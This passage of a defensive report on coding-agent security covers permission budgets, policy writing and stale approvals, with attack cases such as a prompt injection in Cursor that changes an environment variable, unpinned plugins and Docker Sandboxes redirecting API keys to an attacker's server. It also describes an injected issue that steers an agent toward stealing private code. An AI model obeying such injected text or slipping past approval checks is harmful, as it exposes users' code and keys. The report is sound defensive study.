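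Strict labels would also prevent some legitimate work, so these systems need exceptions. A person might allow the agent to release a particular secret, or to treat a stranger's text as trusted for one purpose. In later work, Kolluri and colleagues (2026) had the agent consider labels when planning, which reduced the number of approvals it needed while preserving its usefulness. A digital signature can support an exception by proving that a maintainer wrote the text, though not that the text is safe.

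### Permissions that cost something to keep

The designs so far control whether an action may go ahead. Parkinson and colleagues also want to show the agent how much access each of its options would require. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for a limited time. A program outside the model issues the credentials and draws down the agent's budget for as long as the agent holds them. The agent can see how much of its budget a permission uses and can return the permission early.

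The cost per minute is

ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to breaking Meta's Rule of Two:

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the three properties that the session has acquired. With one property s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget is left. A property stays with the session after the agent returns the permission, because the agent may still remember what it read.

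In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that has to repair a build in a public repository borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then adds write access and holds both for another six minutes at 14 units a minute, so the task uses 9 + 84 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

In the other example, an issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before it runs out of budget. When it tries to open a public pull request, the issuer refuses because the session has already combined untrusted text with private data. This fixed limit on combinations stops the theft. The budget only reduces how much private code the agent can read and for how long.

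The figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, and Parkinson and colleagues don't present them as evidence that the design works. No one has tested whether real models would choose permissions that use less of the budget, or how many legitimate tasks would fail. Models might ignore how much budget each permission uses, or save budget by doing the work badly.

The budget does provide a guarantee, though a loose one. If the agent borrows permissions with a total weight of e at time t, then over any period

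∫ e dt ≤ starting budget + refill + extra budget approved by the owner.

In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent can spend at most 900 units in an hour without extra approvals. That limit alone would let an agent read fifteen repositories for the whole hour, and copying a repository takes much less time than that. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding actions that no one can undo, or requiring approval for each use.

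Every credential also has to go through the issuer. The token that the PocketOS agent found in a file would not have counted against its budget, because no issuer had a record of the agent having it. The limit on combinations hinders some ordinary work. For example, a developer who wants to move private code into a public project may need an exception. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop an agent from working.

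### Turning a request into a policy

Each of these designs enforces a policy that someone has to write. Writing one is fairly easy for a phone app, because the app has a fixed purpose and its developer can list the permissions it needs. But a coding agent receives its task in ordinary language, and what the task involves may become clear only after the agent has started.

Suppose a Larkspur maintainer asks an agent to fix a failing build. At first, the agent only needs to read the code and the build log. It finds in the log that a dependency is out of date, so it needs to contact the registry and change a file. After the update, the build fails again because the workflow uses an old version of Python. The agent now needs permission to edit workflow files, which would also let an attacker change what the pipeline runs.

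A model could write the policy. If it does so from the maintainer's request alone, no stranger can influence the policy, but the model can't foresee the problem with Python. If it updates the policy after reading the log, it can learn of a legitimate need for more access, but the same log may also contain text from a dependency whose author wants the agent to edit the workflow.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes what a correct translation would have to achieve. Call the instruction in ordinary language N and the formal policy P. Both should give the same answer about every action a in every state x that the system can reach:

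P(a, x) = N(a, x).

A program can calculate the left side, but the right side has no exact value because people disagree about what an instruction such as "don't share sensitive data" covers. The project would first have to define which data is sensitive and which sites it trusts. Even then, comparing N with P takes judgement, and a model that makes the comparison can be wrong. The paper lists three open problems: making this comparison reliable, limiting the remaining error and updating P as the task changes.

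Maintainers also have to decide where to enforce the policy. They may want a rule against unapproved releases, but an operating system can detect only that a program is sending data to a server. The registry can identify a release, but not the task the maintainer gave the agent. The rule has to be enforced at a point where software can recognise a release, and there may be several ways to publish.

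A second model that checks the first may catch many mistakes, but attackers can look for text that gets past both. The checker may also block useful work unnecessarily.

If a model leaves out a permission that the task needs, the task fails and someone notices. An unnecessary permission goes unnoticed until an attacker or a confused agent uses it. This is a good argument for letting a model reduce permissions by itself but not increase them. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent narrows an agent's policy automatically but requires approval to widen it.

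Larkspur's maintainers could set a fixed outer limit for each job and let a model choose narrower permissions inside it. If the job that repairs builds had no publishing credential, even a badly wrong choice by the model couldn't lead directly to a release. The limit would also have to exclude workflow files, so that the agent would stop at the Python problem and ask for permission. A maintainer would then have to decide whether the change belongs to the task. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing her the task, the permission requested and what the session has already read. This information would come from the issuer's records, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls the reasons it gives.

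## Does an approval still hold after something changes?

Suppose the Larkspur maintainer decides that the Python fix belongs to the task and lets the agent edit the workflow file. She has judged the request as it looked at that moment. People approve commands, files, plugin versions and network destinations by name, and what a name refers to can change while the name stays the same.

### Approved at noon, run at one

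At noon, one of Larkspur's maintainers approves a command that runs the project's release script. The agent finishes other work first and runs the command at one o'clock. In between, the other maintainer merges a volunteer's pull request that changes the script. The command is still the one the first maintainer approved, but the script it runs now includes changes she hasn't seen.

In security terms, noon is the time of check and one o'clock is the time of use. If someone can exploit the gap between them, the system has a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. Commey's rule closes this gap for a single file by allowing an action only if the name still refers to the same object.

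The gap can last for weeks, because a user can approve a command permanently. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) notes that standing approvals in Codex and Claude Code match the text of a command and don't record the contents of any file. Larkspur's release script could change every day under such an approval without a new prompt. Approved settings can also change. Until version 1.3, once a user had approved a tool server's entry in the settings, Cursor accepted later changes to that entry without asking.

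### A routine command in a changed environment

A command's effect also depends on the environment it runs in. Many programs read settings from environment variables, which are named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Git, for example, uses one to choose the program that displays its output. In a blog post, Docker describes how an attacker could use this against a developer working in Cursor. The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent change the variable with a command built into the shell, which runs without the developer's approval. When the developer later approves a routine Git command, Git starts the attacker's program.

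Cursor implicitly trusted the shell's built-in commands. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a summary of Docker's post, the attack worked even if the user had required approval for every command. Pillar Security reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3 in January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval when its parser can't classify a command.

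The prompt showed the command accurately but left out the setting that made it dangerous. That setting had changed the command's effect before the prompt appeared, so asking the developer twice wouldn't have helped.

Pillar wants the industry to abandon lists of pre-approved commands and let agents run commands freely only in isolated environments. Docker, which offers such an environment, concedes that the attack would still succeed inside it. The attacker's program couldn't copy the developer's login keys, but it could use them while it ran, because Docker passes signing requests to the computer outside the environment.

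### Plugins that may not match their version

A plugin adds commands, tools or written instructions to an agent. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code's plugins run outside any sandbox with all the user's permissions, and that plugin updates have no version pinning or content hash (a fingerprint computed from the code). Reinstalling a plugin therefore installs whatever is on its default branch at that moment.

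Pinning a plugin to one version should keep its code from changing after approval, though it also keeps out fixes. The pin works only if the harness enforces it. In September 2026, AIR Security reported under the name Plugin4Shell that four coding agents did not check that the plugin code they installed matched the pinned version. A user of one of these agents could approve one version and receive different code under the same label.

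The Plugin4Shell finding shows that a version label is not enough to identify code. Instead of relying on the label, a harness can store a hash of the code when the user approves it, hash the code again after every download, and refuse to install anything that doesn't match. A matching hash wouldn't show that the approved code was safe. The finding concerns a missing check and is not evidence that attackers exploited it widely.

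Pipelines have a similar problem when a workflow refers to an outside action by branch name. As Red Hat points out, every run then executes whatever is on that branch, often with a token that can write to the repository. Larkspur's maintainers could approve a workflow, leave its file untouched for a year, and run someone else's new code every week. Referring to the action by commit hash prevents this.

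### A new destination for an approved key

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines. A proxy outside the virtual machines adds the developer's keys to outgoing requests. Packages called kits define an agent or add tools to one, and each kit declares which service it needs and which domains should receive the key.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how approval is intended to work. The first time a developer runs a third-party kit in version 2 of the kit format, she approves each credential it may use and the domains that may receive that credential, and Docker records both. Docker asks again if the kit later requests a domain that the record doesn't cover. Version 1 kits could use their declared credentials without this record.

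Payton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the software did not enforce this rule. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service and ignored the domain. If the developer had approved a kit that sent her Anthropic key to Anthropic, anyone able to publish an update to that kit could name their own server instead. The proxy would then send the real key there without asking the developer.

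The logs wouldn't have helped much. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that the logs didn't show the proxy had added a key to the request, so the traffic looked legitimate. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, first appeared in version 0.43.0 and affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic.

PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker would first have needed to control a kit the victim already used. A stolen GitHub token could expose private code if its permissions allowed it.

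Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy must now respect the approved destinations, which Docker records separately for API keys and for OAuth, a sign-in system that issues tokens. According to IT之家, a record with no approved destination now counts as no approval. SC Media advises users to upgrade and review their earlier approvals.

Two weeks before that release, Docker had tightened a similar check on shared folders in version 0.54.0. According to the release notes, a sandbox will refuse to connect a saved folder if its path now leads to a different directory, and users may have to confirm a kit's permissions again after upgrading because the permission checks use stronger hashes.

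Restrictions, like approvals, can stop holding after something changes. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50676 · Docker · Docker Sandboxes* (2026) describes a rule that blocked ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`. Docker applied the rule when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. A program in a sandbox that survived the restart could then use ICMP to send data to any address.

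### Covering every file that a run reads

An approval of one file can be too narrow even if that file never changes. Larkspur's release workflow might start a build script, which reads a configuration file that lists what goes into the package. If a maintainer approves only the workflow, someone can later change the package by editing the script or the configuration file.

Hossen calls all the repository files that a run is configured to read its authority set. For a task t in a repository with contents R, he writes this set as A(R, t). When someone approves the task, a program records a list of files S and computes a digest from their names and contents. Just before the run, it computes the digest again. The approval remains valid only if

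digest(S, R at execution) = digest(S, R at approval).

For this to be safe, S must contain every file in A(R, t), because changes to files outside S go unnoticed. If S also contains files that the run doesn't read, harmless changes to them end the approval unnecessarily. For tools that load every file in a folder, S must cover the folder itself, or an attacker could add a new file unnoticed. The run must also use the contents that the program checked, because files could otherwise change between the check and the run.

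In his main test, Hossen examined 5,251 past changes, or commits, in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 altered at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched, so a check on that file alone would have missed them. These were ordinary edits by developers, not attacks.

The 54.6% is a rough estimate. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 missed changes, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also searched for projects in which one file hands work to other files, so the figure doesn't apply to repositories in general.

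He then showed what such an edit could do in local copies of two of the projects. In one, the approved workflow used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. A change to one of those files gave a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket it could previously only read. In the other, changing a single line in a settings file lowered the number of approvers required for a high-risk change from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but a check on the authority set rejected them.

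Listing all the necessary files is the hard part. Hossen checked candidate lists for 30 tasks by hand. Only eight were already right, and he dropped seven because he couldn't complete them. He also asked Codex and Claude Code to produce the record for four tasks. In 62 runs, the agents computed the digest correctly 61 times, and their records covered all the necessary files 59 times.

Two of the three failures would have been dangerous. In those runs, Claude Code recorded five workflow files for a Terraform deployment but none of the 42 Terraform files that determined what it deployed. These records looked as valid as the correct ones. Across 16 runs on the same task, the two agents produced five different lists. The experiment used GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models might do better.

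Hossen therefore recommends that the program controlling the approval compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs. An agent may suggest a list, but the program shouldn't rely on it.

His definition covers only files in the repository, so it would not have caught the changed environment variable in Cursor, the mismatched plugins or the redirected key in Docker Sandboxes. The same method could cover some of these if the record also included a plugin's hash or a list of destinations. Docker's repair does this for destinations. Environment variables are harder, because a program may respond to dozens of them and the user may not know which ones matter.

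### What a signature can add

A digest recorded at approval shows whether something has changed since then, but a signature is needed to show who vouches for the changed version. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel et al., 2010) describes an update system that remains secure after an attacker steals some of its signing keys. That design developed into The Update Framework, which Hossen mentions as a way to protect software distribution.

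The system divides authority among several roles with separate keys. For example, one role vouches for the files in an update, while another confirms that the update is recent. An important role can require signatures from several keys, and its owners can keep some of those keys offline. If someone steals one key, the owners can use the others to replace it.

Suppose a Larkspur release needed signatures from any two of three keys, and each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least two would be

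3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

compared with 1% for a single key. The maintainers could also still publish if they lost one key. But thefts are rarely independent. If both maintainers used the same compromised agent on their laptops, an attacker might get two keys at once.

Signatures wouldn't have fixed the Docker flaw. Docker lets kit authors sign their kits, and users can choose to require a valid signature when a kit loads. This helps against a stranger who replaces the kit on its way to the user. But the kit's author, or someone who had stolen enough of the author's signing keys, could sign an update that sent the key to a new destination. The signature would be valid even though the user had never agreed to that destination.

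A digest of the approved version would detect that update, but it would also detect every legitimate one. Users who want updates without constant prompts therefore have to trust the publisher for some kinds of change. Docker's rule is a reasonable compromise because it lets a kit change in many ways without a new approval but requires one for sending a key to a new address.

Update systems such as The Update Framework also put expiry dates on their signed records, so that an attacker can't offer an old version forever. Expiry dates would be useful for standing approvals too. If a maintainer's approval expired after a month, a file that Hossen's method had missed could mislead her for at most a month.

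### Who should answer the prompt?

All these checks end by asking someone to approve the change, and that person may not read the request. People who see the same prompt many times tend to stop paying attention to it, which psychologists call habituation. If almost every request is harmless, approving without reading almost always gives the right result, and the rare harmful request looks much like the others.

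Even an attentive person can only judge what the approval prompt shows. Hossen cites reports of coding agents that displayed a path inside the project while a link sent the change to a different file. He also cites a proposal to have a separate program, instead of the agent, show the real action.

Claude Code's auto mode avoids habituation to approval prompts because a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Repetition doesn't make the classifier less thorough, so it can review every action again after each change, including at night when no user is available.

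Auto mode did well in tests against injected instructions, but deceptive context can mislead a classifier as well as a person, as Rehberger's attack showed. In the Cursor attack, a classifier given only the routine Git command would have had no more grounds to reject it than the developer had. It might have done better if it had also been given the earlier step that changed the variable. The information the harness gives the reviewer may therefore matter as much as whether the reviewer is a person.

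The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued against automatic approval in July 2026. Anthropic has taken the opposite approach by making auto mode the default for terminal sessions.

A company could also let a model approve routine requests and pass unusual ones to a person, but the model would have to recognise which requests are unusual. Hossen tested a narrow version of this ability by asking the agents to raise a flag if a task depended on more files than the approval record could hold. They raised it in 44 of 48 runs where it was needed and in 15 of 16 where it wasn't, so a person receiving the flags would learn almost nothing from them.

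An ordinary program can do the part of the work that requires no judgement, such as comparing two digests or domain names, and persuasive text can't change its result. The person then only has to judge the difference. A prompt showing that a kit used to send the Anthropic key to Anthropic and would now send it to an unknown address is much easier to answer than one that lists all of the kit's permissions again.

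### How often should the system ask again?

Hossen's figures make it possible to compare four rules for ending a standing approval. The table applies each rule to all 5,251 commits.

| What ends the approval | New requests for approval | Relevant changes that pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the command's text | 0 | 542 |
| A change to the approved file | 246 | 296 |
| A change to any file in the authority set | 542 | 0 |
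| Any commit | 5,251 | 0 |

The third rule misses nothing here because Hossen counted only changes to files in the authority sets. In practice, it would miss changes to any file left off the list. The fourth rule is safe even if nobody knows which files matter, but it produces almost ten times as many requests.

The extra approval requests can make people less safe. As an invented example, suppose a maintainer notices 90% of harmful changes when she reviews one commit in ten, but only 20% when she has to review every commit. The stricter rule would let through eight times as many harmful changes, even though she would review all of them. Hossen didn't test how well people review these requests, so we can't tell from his data when the extra requests do more harm than good.

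The right rule also depends on the task. For tasks in which a policy file decides whether to allow a change, only 20 of 1,034 commits would have ended an approval under the third rule, compared with 131 of 277 for workflow steps defined in the same repository. A team might accept having to renew an approval after about 2% of commits, but might soon start ignoring the requests if they came after nearly half.

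Larkspur can avoid the problem for releases, because each release is a single event. A maintainer can approve one exact commit, and the publishing job can build and release only that commit. She then has to give one approval per release, however many changes the volunteers make in between. Hossen recommends approving an exact commit for any run that a project can tie to one.

The weekly dependency job needs a standing approval. The maintainers could let the job run under that approval while the files it reads, its plugins and its permitted destinations stay the same, and require a new approval when any of them changes. A sandbox that keeps the agent away from everything else would further reduce the number of approval requests, as Anthropic's sandbox did.

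But the job runs on a timer, often when no one is available to approve a change. When Docker Sandboxes runs unattended and a kit needs an approval that doesn't exist, it starts the sandbox without the credential. Larkspur's job could do the same, which would keep the key safe but leave the update undone. If both maintainers were on holiday, Larkspur might keep using a dependency with a known flaw for two weeks because no one was there to approve a harmless change to the update script.
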